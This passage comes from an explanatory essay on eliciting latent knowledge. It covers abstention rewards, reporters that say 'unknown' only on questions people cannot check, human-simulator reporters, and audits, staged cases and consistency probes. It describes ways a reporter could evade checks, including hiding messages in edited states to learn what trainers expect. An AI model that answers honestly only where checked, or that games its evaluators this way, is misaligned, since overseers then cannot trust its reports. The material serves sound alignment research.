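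Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for "unknown". The thresholds in this table come from the formula, and the other columns give their results on CRAG.

| Reward for "unknown" | Threshold | Right | Wrong | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

As the formula predicts, a higher reward for "unknown" led to more abstention. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 cut right answers by 6.1 percentage points and wrong ones by 3.6. About 63 per cent of the lost answers were therefore right, which fits a threshold that moved from 50 to 75 per cent. When the reward rose from −0.5 to 0, only about 13 per cent of the lost answers were right, whereas the formula predicts between 25 and 50 per cent. These are net differences between separately trained models, so they are only a rough check.

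Wei and colleagues compared their method with one that uses no rewards. The reward-free method finds the questions that a model gets wrong in all of 256 attempts, relabels them "I don't know" and trains the model to reproduce the labels. On grade-school mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the resulting model abstained 91.3 per cent of the time and got 2.4 per cent right. Before this training, the model had got 83 per cent right, so it now abstained on many questions it could previously answer. The model trained with three rewards got 84.6 per cent right on the same problems.

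Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had less success with three rewards when they repeated the training in *KARL*, using the same two models on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. They report that models often fell into an "abstention trap", in which abstention rose quickly and sometimes reached every question. Early in training, most of the groups of responses that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and "unknown", and "unknown" always scores better in such a group. Once every response in a group is "unknown", the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

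The next table combines both teams' results. The second column gives the share of right answers among the questions the model chose to answer before training.

| Model and test | Right when it answered | Right, before and after | "Unknown", before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, CRAG with documents (Wei and colleagues) | 56% | 49.0%, 50.4% | 12.6%, 32.3% |
| Llama, CRAG with documents (Wei and colleagues) | 53% | 48.8%, 56.6% | 7.7%, 24.0% |
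| Llama, CRAG without documents (Wei and colleagues) | 47% | 40.1%, 38.7% | 15.4%, 45.0% |
| Llama, Natural Questions (Gao and colleagues) | 41% | 38.7%, 34.9% | 6.0%, 53.6% |
| Qwen, CRAG without documents (Wei and colleagues) | 39% | 30.6%, 24.9% | 21.3%, 66.4% |
| Qwen, Natural Questions (Gao and colleagues) | 34% | 23.0%, 11.9% | 32.5%, 83.0% |

The share of right answers rose in the two cases where the model started above the 50 per cent threshold and fell in the four where it started below. This alone does not show that the models abstained too much, because a model that stops guessing at 20 per cent confidence loses one right answer for every four wrong ones it avoids, and with L = 1 it should abstain. On Natural Questions, the answers Qwen abandoned had been right only about 22 per cent of the time.

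Other results are better evidence that the models missed a chance to learn. When Gao and colleagues rewarded only right answers, Qwen got 37 per cent right on Natural Questions and Llama got 56.3 per cent, although neither abstained any more. They then designed a reward that counts "unknown" as wrong if any response in the group is right, and as right if none is. They began training with a reward for right answers only, on part of the data, so that the model would learn what it could before it learned to abstain. Llama then got 42.7 per cent right and 16.7 per cent wrong. With L = 1 and s = 0, that earns 26 points per hundred questions, compared with 23.4 for the model trained on exactly that scoring.

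Two other papers from 2026 treat the reward for "unknown" as adjustable. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a fixed reward to control how often a model gives up partway through its reasoning. *TIAR* (2026) makes the reward depend on how hard the question is. The reward is the expected loss avoided by abstaining minus the expected gain missed, which comes to 1 − 2p when right and wrong answers score 1 and −1 and p is the probability of answering correctly. Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, which is less than 1 − 2p exactly when p is below 50 per cent, so this reward strengthens the incentive on either side of the threshold without moving it.

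### How training can silence a model that knows

Che and colleagues show that training can produce near-total abstention even when a better strategy is available. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, and let m = p(1 + L) − L be the expected score for answering it. Since "unknown" scores zero, the overall expected score is a × m. The probability a depends on an internal number v through the formula a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Training changes v in proportion to the slope of the expected score with respect to v, which is a(1 − a)m. This slope is close to zero when a is, so training does little to make a model that has almost stopped answering start again, even if answering would have a higher expected score.

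Trainers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but it may not prevent this. For the choice between answering and abstaining, the penalty's gradient contains the same factor, a(1 − a), and shrinks at the same rate.

The model stops answering questions it knows because its decisions about different questions are linked. If answering everything loses points on average, the first steps of training lower the probability of answering on all questions. Like the reporter that could not tell its 99 per cent questions from its 41 per cent ones, the model cannot yet separate the questions it knows from the rest. It might learn the difference eventually, but by then it gives too few answers to learn much from. Meanwhile its average score rises from below zero towards zero, so the training record looks like steady improvement.

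Che and colleagues tested this on a small version of Qwen2.5, using trivia questions chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. The model had to begin each response with one of two markers, for answering or refusing. The researchers tracked 500 questions that the model could answer well and that were kept out of training. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. The result was the same in all three runs. In control runs, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and the median stayed at 1.000, so the losses on hard questions had made the model refuse easy ones.

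A larger model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps. It almost never answered for about 6,000 steps, then partly recovered, ending with an average probability of answering of 0.65. The larger model was run only once, both models belong to one family, and Che and colleagues have not tested refusals in free text. Still, this unintended collapse is the clearest case here of a model saying "unknown" to questions it can demonstrably answer.

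They also found that a common training method, which divides each group's scores by their spread, can change the threshold. When answers are rare, a group may contain one answer and the rest "unknown". Dividing by the spread then gives a wrong answer the same weight whether its penalty was 1 or 9, so the effective threshold is 50 per cent whatever threshold the trainers chose. Wei and colleagues had set L at 1, which already puts the threshold at 50 per cent, so this could not affect them. Che and colleagues also think it plausible that the earlier training data were easy enough to avoid a collapse. The starting accuracies in the table fit that explanation for CRAG with documents.

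As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose removing "unknown" from training. The model always answers and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1, and people apply the threshold afterwards. The score for c is 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right and 1 − c² if it is wrong. This is a form of the Brier score, and its average is highest when c equals the true probability of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already trained language models with a Brier score and a reward for correctness, and report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that accuracy and calibration both improved.

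The reward for correctness is necessary because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get full marks by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Che and colleagues show that the reward for a right answer must carry more weight than the Brier score to remove this incentive everywhere. With twice the weight, the share of questions on which their small model's confidence passed the threshold rose from 47 to about 80 per cent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. They read the confidence from the model's internal state with a simple trained readout, so the results don't show that the model could state it in words.

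In the SmartVault example, the reporter would then answer "yes, 85 per cent" and the operator would decide whether 85 per cent is enough. The reporter could still falsely report 50 per cent confidence, but it would lose points for doing so on a question whose answer is checked.

### A hallucination rate of zero

Constant abstention can also look good in published test results. AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. According to Che and colleagues, it deducts one point for each wrong answer. They cite results from 2025 in which at least 33 of more than 36 leading models scored below zero. A model that answered "unknown" to every question would have scored zero and beaten all 33.

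Constant abstention looks even better if a tester reports a "hallucination rate", defined as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly.

If W is the number of wrong answers and U the number of abstentions, the rate is W/(W + U). The formula doesn't include right answers. A model that always abstains has W = 0 and a perfect rate of 0 per cent.

The rate can mislead in less extreme cases too. Suppose two models are each asked 1,000 questions. The first gets 900 right and 60 wrong and abstains on 40, so its rate is 60 per cent. The second gets 100 right and 36 wrong and abstains on 864, so its rate is 4 per cent. But 26 per cent of the answers the second model gives are wrong, compared with 6 per cent for the first. The rate is still useful as a measure of how often a model guesses when it fails to give the right answer. A low rate may reflect a model's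 good judgement about what it knows, but its accuracy and coverage are also needed to distinguish that from excessive caution.

### What the price achieves on checked questions

If trainers score the 300 of the 1,000 SmartVault plans that people can follow, with L = 4 and s = 0, the direct translator answers all 300 correctly and gets 300 points. The reporter that always says "unknown" gets none. Suitable values of L and s therefore make constant abstention a losing strategy on checked questions, as long as the predictor is confident enough on some of them and the reporter can tell which ones. Trainers also have to make sure that training finds the better strategy. The collapse of the Qwen models shows that it may not, but trainers could detect this failure by measuring coverage on questions the model is known to answer well.

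The same penalty doesn't distinguish the direct translator from the selective abstainer. Both get 300 points, because the selective abstainer says "unknown" only about the 700 plans that nobody can score.

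## Why penalties on checked questions do not govern unchecked ones

The tie at 300 points does not depend on the particular values of L and s. It follows from an argument that applies to any score based on checked answers:

1. The training score depends only on the reporter's answers to checked questions.
2. Two reporters that give the same answers to all the checked questions therefore get the same score.
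3. An honest reporter and a selective abstainer can give the same answers to all the checked questions.
4. The score therefore cannot favour the honest reporter over the selective abstainer.

Trainers could also give points for unchecked questions, but they would have to base those points on something other than the truth. If they reward answers that seem right to them, they train a human simulator. If they reward anything except "unknown", they encourage guessing. A score can also depend on the reporter's size or speed, so two reporters with identical answers may score differently.

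The honest reporter and the selective abstainer can agree on every checked question only if something sets those questions apart from the rest. For example, suppose people can follow plans of up to 50 steps. A reporter that says "unknown" for every longer plan is a selective abstainer, even if nothing inside it represents people or checking. But if the reporter couldn't tell checked questions from unchecked ones, it would have to treat them alike, and the third premise would fail. Several of the remedies discussed below try to make the two kinds of question indistinguishable to the reporter.

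This shows only that the score does not determine which reporter training produces. With three possible answers for each of the 700 unchecked plans, there are 3^700 (about 10^334) ways to answer them, all compatible with the same 300 points. Most are nonsense that no realistic training would find. Christiano and colleagues set aside reporters that answer correctly except in 2022, when they say "banana", because they expect ordinary techniques for keeping models simple to rule these out.

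Selective abstention also needs an extra rule, but a much less arbitrary one. The reporter already uses "unknown" in training, and the predictor is probably unsure more often about complicated plans than about simple ones, so a reporter could easily learn to say "unknown" to anything complicated. The small Qwen model that Che and colleagues trained even refused easy questions after losing points on hard ones. This doesn't show how likely training is to produce a selective abstainer, but such a reporter is a more serious candidate than the banana reporter.

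### The two impossibility theorems

Friedl and colleagues prove a version of this argument for agents that always name an answer. In one of their examples, an agent judges whether code is correct, and a human engineer correctly labels every training example. Later the agent judges code with faults too subtle for the engineer to detect. It may have learned to predict whether code is correct, or what the engineer would say. Both agents would perform perfectly in training and give different answers only on code that fools the engineer.

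The proof of the second theorem, about an evaluator who is perfect in training, compares two scoring rules. The first gives a point for the answer most likely to be true, and the second gives a point for agreeing with the engineer. As long as the engineer makes no mistakes, the same answers are best under both rules. On the subtly faulty code, the best answer is "incorrect" under the first rule and "correct" under the second. An agent that always gives the best answer under the second rule therefore gets full marks in training but fails on the faulty code. Training may produce this agent if it may produce any agent that gets full marks.

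Friedl and colleagues' theorem assumes that training is indifferent between equally capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may produce either the honest agent or the simulator. The result depends heavily on this assumption. Given it, the theorem only requires that the simulator be fully capable, which the code example makes fairly clear. Actual training methods favour some solutions over others, but developers have no guarantee of honesty until they can explain why their method would produce the honest agent.

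The first theorem, about an evaluator who makes mistakes in training, doesn't need the assumption of indifference. Suppose the engineer always overlooks faults that appear only with very large inputs and labels such code "correct". The agent then gets a point for "correct" and nothing for "incorrect", so an agent capable enough to recognise both the fault and the engineer's blind spot must repeat the mistake to get the highest score. Friedl and colleagues distinguish this from noise. If the engineer mislabels one example in fifty at random, the agent cannot predict which one, and the true answer may still have the highest expected score every time.

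This theorem holds for "almost all" environments in which the best answer depends on the facts and the agent's answers don't influence the events that determine its score. A reporter trained on recorded cases meets the second condition, but a SmartVault in use would not, because the operator chooses plans based on the answers.

Friedl and colleagues also explain why economists' methods for getting people to reveal private information don't solve the problem. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. That works because the seller hands over the object. A reporter has to be honest even when no reward follows, so its training has to produce a habit of honesty that lasts after the rewards stop.

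Friedl and colleagues' theorems don't include "unknown" among the possible answers, but the reasoning behind the second one applies without further changes once it is added. The trainers might intend the scoring with L = 4 and s = 0. A different goal could award the same points whenever people can check the answer, and otherwise award one point for "unknown" and nothing for any other answer. The two goals award the same points throughout training, because people can check every training question. They reward different answers later, whenever the predictor is sure of something that people cannot check. An agent that is optimal for the second goal is a selective abstainer, so an indifferent training method may produce one. Friedl and colleagues do not state this result.

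### "Unknown" as a training label

If trainers teach abstention by example, with people writing "unknown" on any plan they are unsure about, a reporter that copies people can outscore the direct translator. Suppose people label all 1,000 plans, writing "yes" on the 300 they can follow and "unknown" on the other 700, and the reporter earns one point for each label it matches. A reporter that copies them gets 1,000 points. The direct translator gets 350, because it matches the 300 "yes" labels and the 50 "unknown" labels on plans about which its predictor is also unsure. It loses the other 650 points by answering questions to which it knows the answer.

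The two reporters would have tied if the trainers had left out the 700 plans. Because the trainers included them with the label "unknown", the copying reporter clearly wins.

The human simulator benefits from any systematic error in the labels, as Christiano and colleagues warn. An "unknown" label looks correct because it truthfully describes the person who wrote it. But the reporter's "unknown" is supposed to describe the predictor, and by that standard 650 of the 700 labels are wrong. A reporter can learn the pattern in these errors, because people tend to be unsure about the same plans. This is the situation in the first theorem of Friedl and colleagues, except that the errors come from human doubt instead of a human mistake. If tired labellers had written "unknown" on a random tenth of the easy plans, the damage would be much smaller, because "yes" would still be the best guess for each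 of those plans.

A few bad labels might do no harm if something else in training favored the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, training can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. In the example above, the error rate is 65 per cent.

Christiano and colleagues would rather have people make no judgement when they are unsure, and they suggest training an AI critic to point out how a person's answer might be wrong. This helps as long as examples without a judgement are left out of the score. If someone labels those examples "unknown" instead, the critic makes the problem worse, because each doubt it raises adds another "unknown" label for the reporter to copy. Even when the examples are left out, a good critic reduces the number of checked questions. Christiano and colleagues concede that a sophisticated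 enough AI might be able to make a person doubt anything, and they rely on other safeguards against that.

Trainers can sometimes be sure that "unknown" is the right label. They could encrypt a random message, destroy the key, and ask the reporter what the message said. Such examples reward honest abstention, but a selective abstainer also answers them correctly because they are checked questions.

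### Random audits

Instead of labelling every difficult plan, trainers could pick a few at random and investigate them at great expense, for instance by running each one in a test vault and then taking the building apart. Let q be the chance that they audit a given plan, and suppose they give no points for plans they don't audit. If the reporter has confidence p in its answer, its expected score is q(p(1 + L) − L) for answering and qs for saying "unknown". Since q multiplies both, it doesn't affect which is larger, and the threshold is the same as for checked questions. Even rare audits therefore make it worthwhile to answer truthfully, as long as the reporter cannot predict which plans will be audited.

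With q at 2 per cent, trainers would audit about 14 of the 700 plans. The direct translator would answer about 13 of these correctly and earn 313 points in all, while a reporter that said "unknown" to all 700 would stay at 300. Trainers can increase this small advantage by giving audited plans more weight, but other incentives could easily cancel it. For example, suppose raters gave "unknown" a twentieth of a point for sounding careful whenever there was no audit. A certain and correct answer would then earn less on average than "unknown" until the audit rate reached nearly 5 per cent.

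An audit establishes what happened to the diamond but not what the predictor knew. A reporter that abstains selectively loses points for not giving the correct answer, so the penalty does not require proof that it withheld anything.

But trainers can audit only the plans they can investigate. Suppose they can establish the truth about 200 of the 700 plans, and the other 500 leave no evidence that any inspector could interpret. They audit 20 of the 200 at random. The direct translator's predictor is unsure about 10 of the 200 and 40 of the 500. A reporter that can tell the two groups apart could answer honestly about the 200 and say "unknown" to all 500 of the others.

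| Audits | Direct translator | "Unknown" to all 700 | "Unknown" only where no audit is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 14, drawn from all 700 | 313 | 300 | 313 |
| 20, drawn from the 200 | 319 | 300 | 319 |

*Average points with L = 4 and s = 0. In the first row, no audit is possible for any of the 700 plans. In the second, an audit is possible for all of them.*

In the last row, the audits raise the number of plans the best-scoring abstainer answers from 300 to 490. But it still ties with the direct translator, and it abstains on 460 plans whose outcome its predictor knows. These probably include the most dangerous plans, since tampering that defeats the camera may defeat the inspectors too. Randomizing the audits within the 200 makes no difference, because they would have to be unpredictable across all 700 plans, and the trainers cannot arrange that if they have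 no way to grade the other 500.

A capable reporter may well be able to tell checked questions from unchecked ones. Christiano and colleagues discuss models that reason about how to reach a low loss. They say a sufficiently powerful one probably "knows" whether an input could plausibly appear in the training set, and might behave very differently on inputs that could not. A weaker reporter might still pick up a rough sign of the difference, such as the length of the plan.

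### Answers that the trainers secretly know

Trainers could also stage cases that look impossible to check. A trainer swaps the diamond for a replica, keeps the swap off camera, and asks the reporter whether the diamond is in the vault. The trainer knows the answer is "no", but a reporter that abstains whenever the video is insufficient would say "unknown" and be penalized.

Staging a swap is difficult because the predictor must know that the diamond was swapped but not that a trainer knows the answer. If it doesn't know about the swap, "unknown" is an honest answer and the test is uninformative. If it does, it may also have worked out who made the swap, which would give the reporter access to the fact that a trainer knows the answer. Staging therefore works best on predictors that understand the vault well but know little about the people around it.

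The human-operator strategy of Christiano and colleagues is a more developed form of the same idea. The operator has an advantage over observers because choosing a trick is easier than noticing one. If the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of, the operator might think of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and use number 9. An observer who thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds no sign of them and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that copies the observer makes the same mistake. The direct translator answers correctly because the predictor had to model the trick to forecast the video.

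The strategy fails against the reporter that makes the best inferences it can within the human picture of the world. This reporter checks for all 100 vulnerabilities and finds number 9. It will miss the operator's trick only if the predictor also missed it, and in that case the direct translator gives the wrong answer too. Christiano and colleagues conclude that no training example gives the direct translator an advantage. The two reporters give different answers later, when the SmartVault finds a plan that corrupts the computer's memory through a property of transistors that no human knows about. The direct translator reports the tampering, but the other reporter can't represent it within the human picture of the world.

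If "unknown" is available, the second reporter might answer "unknown" about such a plan or might say that the diamond is safe. Both answers fit its training perfectly, and which one it gives depends on whether a very able person would find the plan suspicious or harmless.

The operator's labels can also penalize an honest reporter unfairly. Christiano and colleagues mention an operator who writes some text and encrypts it, so perhaps only the operator knows what it says. An honest reporter that abstains then misses a point that no reporter could have earned, which is harmless if all the candidates miss it equally.

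Trainers can check more questions by giving the operator AI assistants that speed up scientific research. An operator who understands more can devise and correctly label tricks that rely on newer knowledge. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network directly may take fewer resources, for some kinds of knowledge, than any process that people can follow. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. With limited resources, the predictor could therefore stay ahead of the best-informed operator. They think a method should work even if this happens, but they don't claim to know that it will. Each improvement is still worth having because it turns some unchecked questions into checked ones, even if others remain unchecked.

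### Demski's counterfactual scenarios

A human operator can only stage events that a human can carry out. Abram Demski, who won a prize in ARC's ELK contest, proposed a way around this limit. Trainers start with an ordinary case in which the diamond is safe. They ask the reporter for the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that would make the reporter answer that someone has stolen the diamond, while leaving the forecast video unchanged. They make the change, reset the reporter so it doesn't remember the request, and present the altered state as a real case.

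If the change does what the trainers asked for, they know that the diamond is gone, however complicated the altered state is. A human simulator answers that the diamond is safe, because everything looks fine in the video. A selective abstainer answers "unknown", because the case looks like one that people cannot check. Both lose points, but the direct translator does not.

Trainers might even see signs of selective abstention before the test begins. A selective abstainer answers "stolen" only if people can check, so the smallest change that makes it give that answer may be one that makes the theft visible. If the trainers require the video to stay the same, the abstainer may be unable to suggest any change. That would be a reason for suspicion, although an honest reporter might also have trouble if the predictor's state were hard to edit.

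ARC's review of the prize entries raised two objections. The reporter's answer may depend on many scattered parts of the predictor, so that changing one fact would disturb many others. The reporter could also hide a message in the altered state and read it after the reset to learn what the trainers had asked for. It could even write the message without making the change. It would then know what the trainers believed and could give the answer they expected.

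Random noise might erase the message, but the reporter could repeat it in many places, and the noise might disturb an honest reporter's answers more than a dishonest one's. Trainers could also have one reporter make the change and a different one answer the questions. This works unless both encode messages the same way. The method therefore cannot guarantee honesty, though it would still make dishonesty harder. These objections provide little evidence about how often ordinary training would produce a reporter that leaves itself messages.

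### Requiring one answer beyond the easy cases

All these methods extend the range of questions that trainers can score. One could instead define success as requiring a reporter to go beyond that range. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to the 2021 report, does this for ontology identification, the report's term for matching the predictor's picture of the world to the human one. An automatic method receives a predictor and a finite set of correctly labelled easy cases, and has to find a reporter that is both conservative and helpful. Conservative means that the reporter never says "yes" when the true answer is "no", and helpful means that it says "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

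The reporter may answer "no" when the true answer is "yes", so its "no" works much like "unknown" for an operator who rejects every doubtful plan. If the reporter did not have to be helpful, a method could solve the problem trivially by memorising the training examples and refusing to answer anything else, which is the purest form of selective abstention. Random answers would be enough if the reporter did not have to be cautious.

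Asking for one extra case has large consequences because trainers can repeat the process. Suppose the reporter correctly says "yes" to a 301st plan in the SmartVault. Trainers can add this plan to the easy set, train a new predictor and reporter, and get a correct "yes" to a 302nd. If none of the reporters ever wrongly says "yes", trainers can accept a "yes" from any of them without error. If trainers can always find a predictor whose workings settle at least one more case, they can continue until every case is answered correctly.

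*Implications of automated ontology identification* treats this as a reason to doubt that such a method can exist. To answer every case, a reporter would have to apply human ideas in situations that no human has considered, and that seems to require knowing what people care about. An example offered in the discussion in support of the post is surgery that turns a dog into its mirror image. The dog's body would be perfectly healthy, but it would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. Doing the same to a diamond would harm nobody. A few easy examples don't obviously teach a reporter which changes matter. The post tries to prove that such a method is impossible but doesn't succeed.

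One commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* imagines two worlds in which the easy cases all have the same labels but the true answer to another case differs. A reporter that must never wrongly say "yes" has to say "no" to that case in both worlds. This restates the argument from the beginning of this section and suggests that a strict enough demand for safety forces a reporter to abstain. The reply is that the same reasoning would rule out machines learning to tell cats from dogs, which they do. But they learn it without any guarantee, so the reply does not answer the objection to a guarantee.

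The same commenter points out that a reporter could satisfy the demand for helpfulness and still learn almost nothing. Suppose the task is to recognise essays about astrology, and the easy set contains simple essays of up to 100,000 characters. A reporter could accept essays that are one character longer if the last character is a blank space, then two characters longer if the last two are blank, and so on. Each step adds new cases, but none is really harder. The reply accepts this and suggests requiring the reporter to solve a certain percentage of the remaining cases. For the SmartVault, that would mean setting a minimum coverage for the 700 unchecked plans.

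Small errors also build up. If each new "yes" has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance of adding all 600 remaining safe plans without a mistake is about 55 per cent. Any wrong addition then becomes a training label for everything that follows.

Another objection is that a reporter doesn't need to answer every question. It could recognise the easy cases, solve some of the hard ones and say "ambiguous" to the rest, and the operator could choose among the plans with a clear "yes". This seems right for the SmartVault, which needs only one good plan at a time, but allowing "ambiguous" gives the reporter another way to avoid questions that people cannot check.

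Trainers can see whether a reporter has answered "yes" to a question outside the easy set, but they can't check whether that answer is correct, because they excluded the question when they couldn't answer it themselves.

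## Penalties that need no correct answer

Trainers can count how often a reporter answers "unknown" to unchecked questions, so they could penalise each "unknown" or require the reporter to answer a minimum share of them. They could also penalise answers that are unsure, inconsistent, monotonous or slow to compute. Trainers can apply these penalties without knowing the correct answers, so they can use them on the 700 SmartVault plans that people cannot follow. But the penalties don't distinguish true answers from false ones. If a penalty eliminates "unknown", the operator still needs to know what kind of answer will replace it.

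### Charging for "unknown"

Suppose trainers keep L = 4 and s = 0 for the 300 checked plans and deduct 0.1 points for each "unknown" about the other 700. The reporter still needs 80 per cent confidence to answer about a checked plan. On an unchecked plan, any answer scores 0, right or wrong, and "unknown" scores −0.1, so answering is better at any level of confidence.

The selective abstainer drops from 300 points to 230. The direct translator drops to 295, because its predictor is uncertain about 50 of the unchecked plans and it answers "unknown" for those. The human simulator that can say only "yes" or "no" keeps its 300 points. The penalty therefore gives the selective abstainer the lowest score, but it also puts the human simulator ahead of the honest direct translator, which can catch up only by guessing about the 50 plans.

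A coverage target can leave room for honest doubt. Of the 700 plans, the predictor is sure that 560 are safe and that 90 lose the diamond, so the direct translator answers 650. It passes if trainers require answers to 90 per cent of the plans, which is 630. But trainers don't know in advance how much the predictor knows. If they require 99 per cent, the direct translator has to guess on 43 plans. If they require too little, the reporter can choose which plans to leave out. Under a target of 80 per cent, a reporter could say "yes" to the 560 and "unknown" to the rest, including all 90 that lose the diamond. That would do harm only if the operator accepts plans that get an "unknown".

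Any substantive answer avoids the penalty for "unknown", so a reporter will tend to give whichever one it can produce most easily. A reporter that copies people's doubts can easily give their best guess. For example, a person who gives a plan a 60 per cent chance of being safe will say "yes" if pressed, and a reporter that copies this person under the penalty becomes a confident human simulator.

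Whether that is worse than abstention depends on how the operator treats "unknown". An operator who rejects every "unknown" runs no risk with a selective abstainer, because only the 300 checked plans get through. If the penalty turns the abstainer into a human simulator, a randomly chosen plan has a 10 per cent chance of losing the diamond. If the reporter instead becomes a direct translator that guesses "yes" when unsure, the risk is about 1 per cent. This operator should therefore want the penalty only if the 300 plans are not good enough to stop the robbers and there is some separate reason to expect the translator. An operator who accepts every "unknown" already runs all 1,000 plans, so the penalty adds no risk.

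However, a false "yes" about the diamond is easier to expose than a false "unknown" about the predictor. Suppose trainers audit 20 plans at random from the 200 they can investigate. If one in seven of those plans loses the diamond, the same rate as among all 700, the audits have about a 95 per cent chance of catching a human simulator in at least one false "yes". But they would catch nothing if all the thefts were among the 500 plans that leave no evidence. Forcing answers therefore makes most sense in tests, where nobody acts on them.

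### Contrast-consistent search

A reporter that states probabilities can abstain without saying "unknown" by answering "50 per cent" to every yes-or-no question. A penalty on the word "unknown" would not apply to that answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, where they tried to extract answers from language models without labels.

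Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), pairs each question with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". After the language model reads both versions, a probe, which is a small trained readout of the model's internal state, gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". The probe acts as a very simple reporter. To stop it from just detecting the last word, Burns and colleagues subtract the average internal state of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version's state, and do the same for the "No" versions.

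Exactly one version of each question is true, so the two probabilities should add up to 1. The consistency term, [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]², penalises any departure from this. A probe can make this term zero by answering 0.5 to everything, so Burns and colleagues add a confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻)², which is zero only if the probe gives one of the versions a probability of 0. Training minimises the sum of the two terms, averaged over the questions.

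| (p⁺, p⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The constant answer of 50 per cent now receives a penalty of 0.25 per question, while a firm "yes" or "no" receives none. The row for (0, 0) shows why the confidence term would not be enough alone. If the probe has to give the same number every time, the penalty is lowest at 0.4. CCS gets its final answer by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, here 0.4 and 0.6, so the result is still 50 per cent, with a slightly lower penalty.

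The confidence term also penalises justified uncertainty. A probe that correctly gives a probability of 70 per cent incurs a penalty of 0.09, which it could avoid by giving an answer with full certainty. This works like the flat penalty, except that it rises gradually with uncertainty.

On average over five language models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on the correct labels gave 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real ones to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered the accuracy of direct questioning on UnifiedQA from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on that model did not fall. This suggested that CCS could find something closer to the model's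 knowledge than its answers were.

### Other features with the same loss

The main objection is that the loss cannot distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. In the last two rows of the table, where a thief has taped a photograph to the lens, the direct translator gives (0, 1) and the human simulator gives (1, 0), and both have a loss of zero. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that a probe has the lowest possible loss if it gives (1, 0) to one group of questions and (0, 1) to the other, whatever rule sorts them into groups. The rule could be whether the question contains an even number of letters.

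They also prove a version for imperfect probes, with the confidence term changed to treat probabilities near 1 like those near 0. Suppose a probe gives (0.9, 0.2) for some question. Subtracting each number from 1 gives (0.1, 0.8), which reverses the answer and leaves the loss at 0.02. Any selection of answers could be flipped this way without changing the total loss.

These theorems show that a bad probe can have a perfect loss, but not that such a probe can be simple or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which they asked Chinchilla, a language model, whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values,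 had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

In another experiment, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes reported Alice's opinion instead of the review's. This looks a lot like a human simulator, although Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as always giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but did not include her answer to the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted what she would say. The other methods mostly gave the correct answer.

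More elaborate consistency rules might exclude bananas, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that they would exclude Alice's beliefs. A sensible person's beliefs are consistent too, and representing them would help a model predict human text. A human simulator would probably pass most consistency tests that people could write. The confidence term would even push the simulator towards certainty, since the penalty is 0.16 when the simulated person is 60 per cent sure and zero when that person is certain.

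### Labels that predict one another

Later methods use more of what the language model has learned. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) label a collection of statements as true or false so that the model can predict each label from all the others, which they call mutual predictability. Their search starts from a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or revises one label at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise a score based on mutual predictability.

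This method also has a trivial solution, because labelling everything "true" would make each label easy to predict. Wen and colleagues guard against it by subtracting points for logical contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct, or saying both that response A is better than response B and that B is better than A. Without this penalty, the search almost always gave every item the same label when comparing chatbot responses, but rarely did so on a test of common misconceptions.

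The guard was designed for two labels. If "unknown" were a third, the search could assign it to both members of every pair without breaking either rule, and the labels would be perfectly predictable. Trainers could require that one member of each pair be labeled true, but that would again force a choice even when the model had no basis for one.

With only "true" and "false" available, the method did much better than CCS. On the misconceptions test, a model trained on its own labels was right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 92.0 per cent after training on the correct labels and 63 per cent for CCS. Wen and colleagues also tried a task that people do badly, which was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right 60 per cent of the time and the method about 80 per cent, as good as training on correct labels. The model was not just copying human judgement,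 so this is evidence that answers produced without labels can go beyond what people know.

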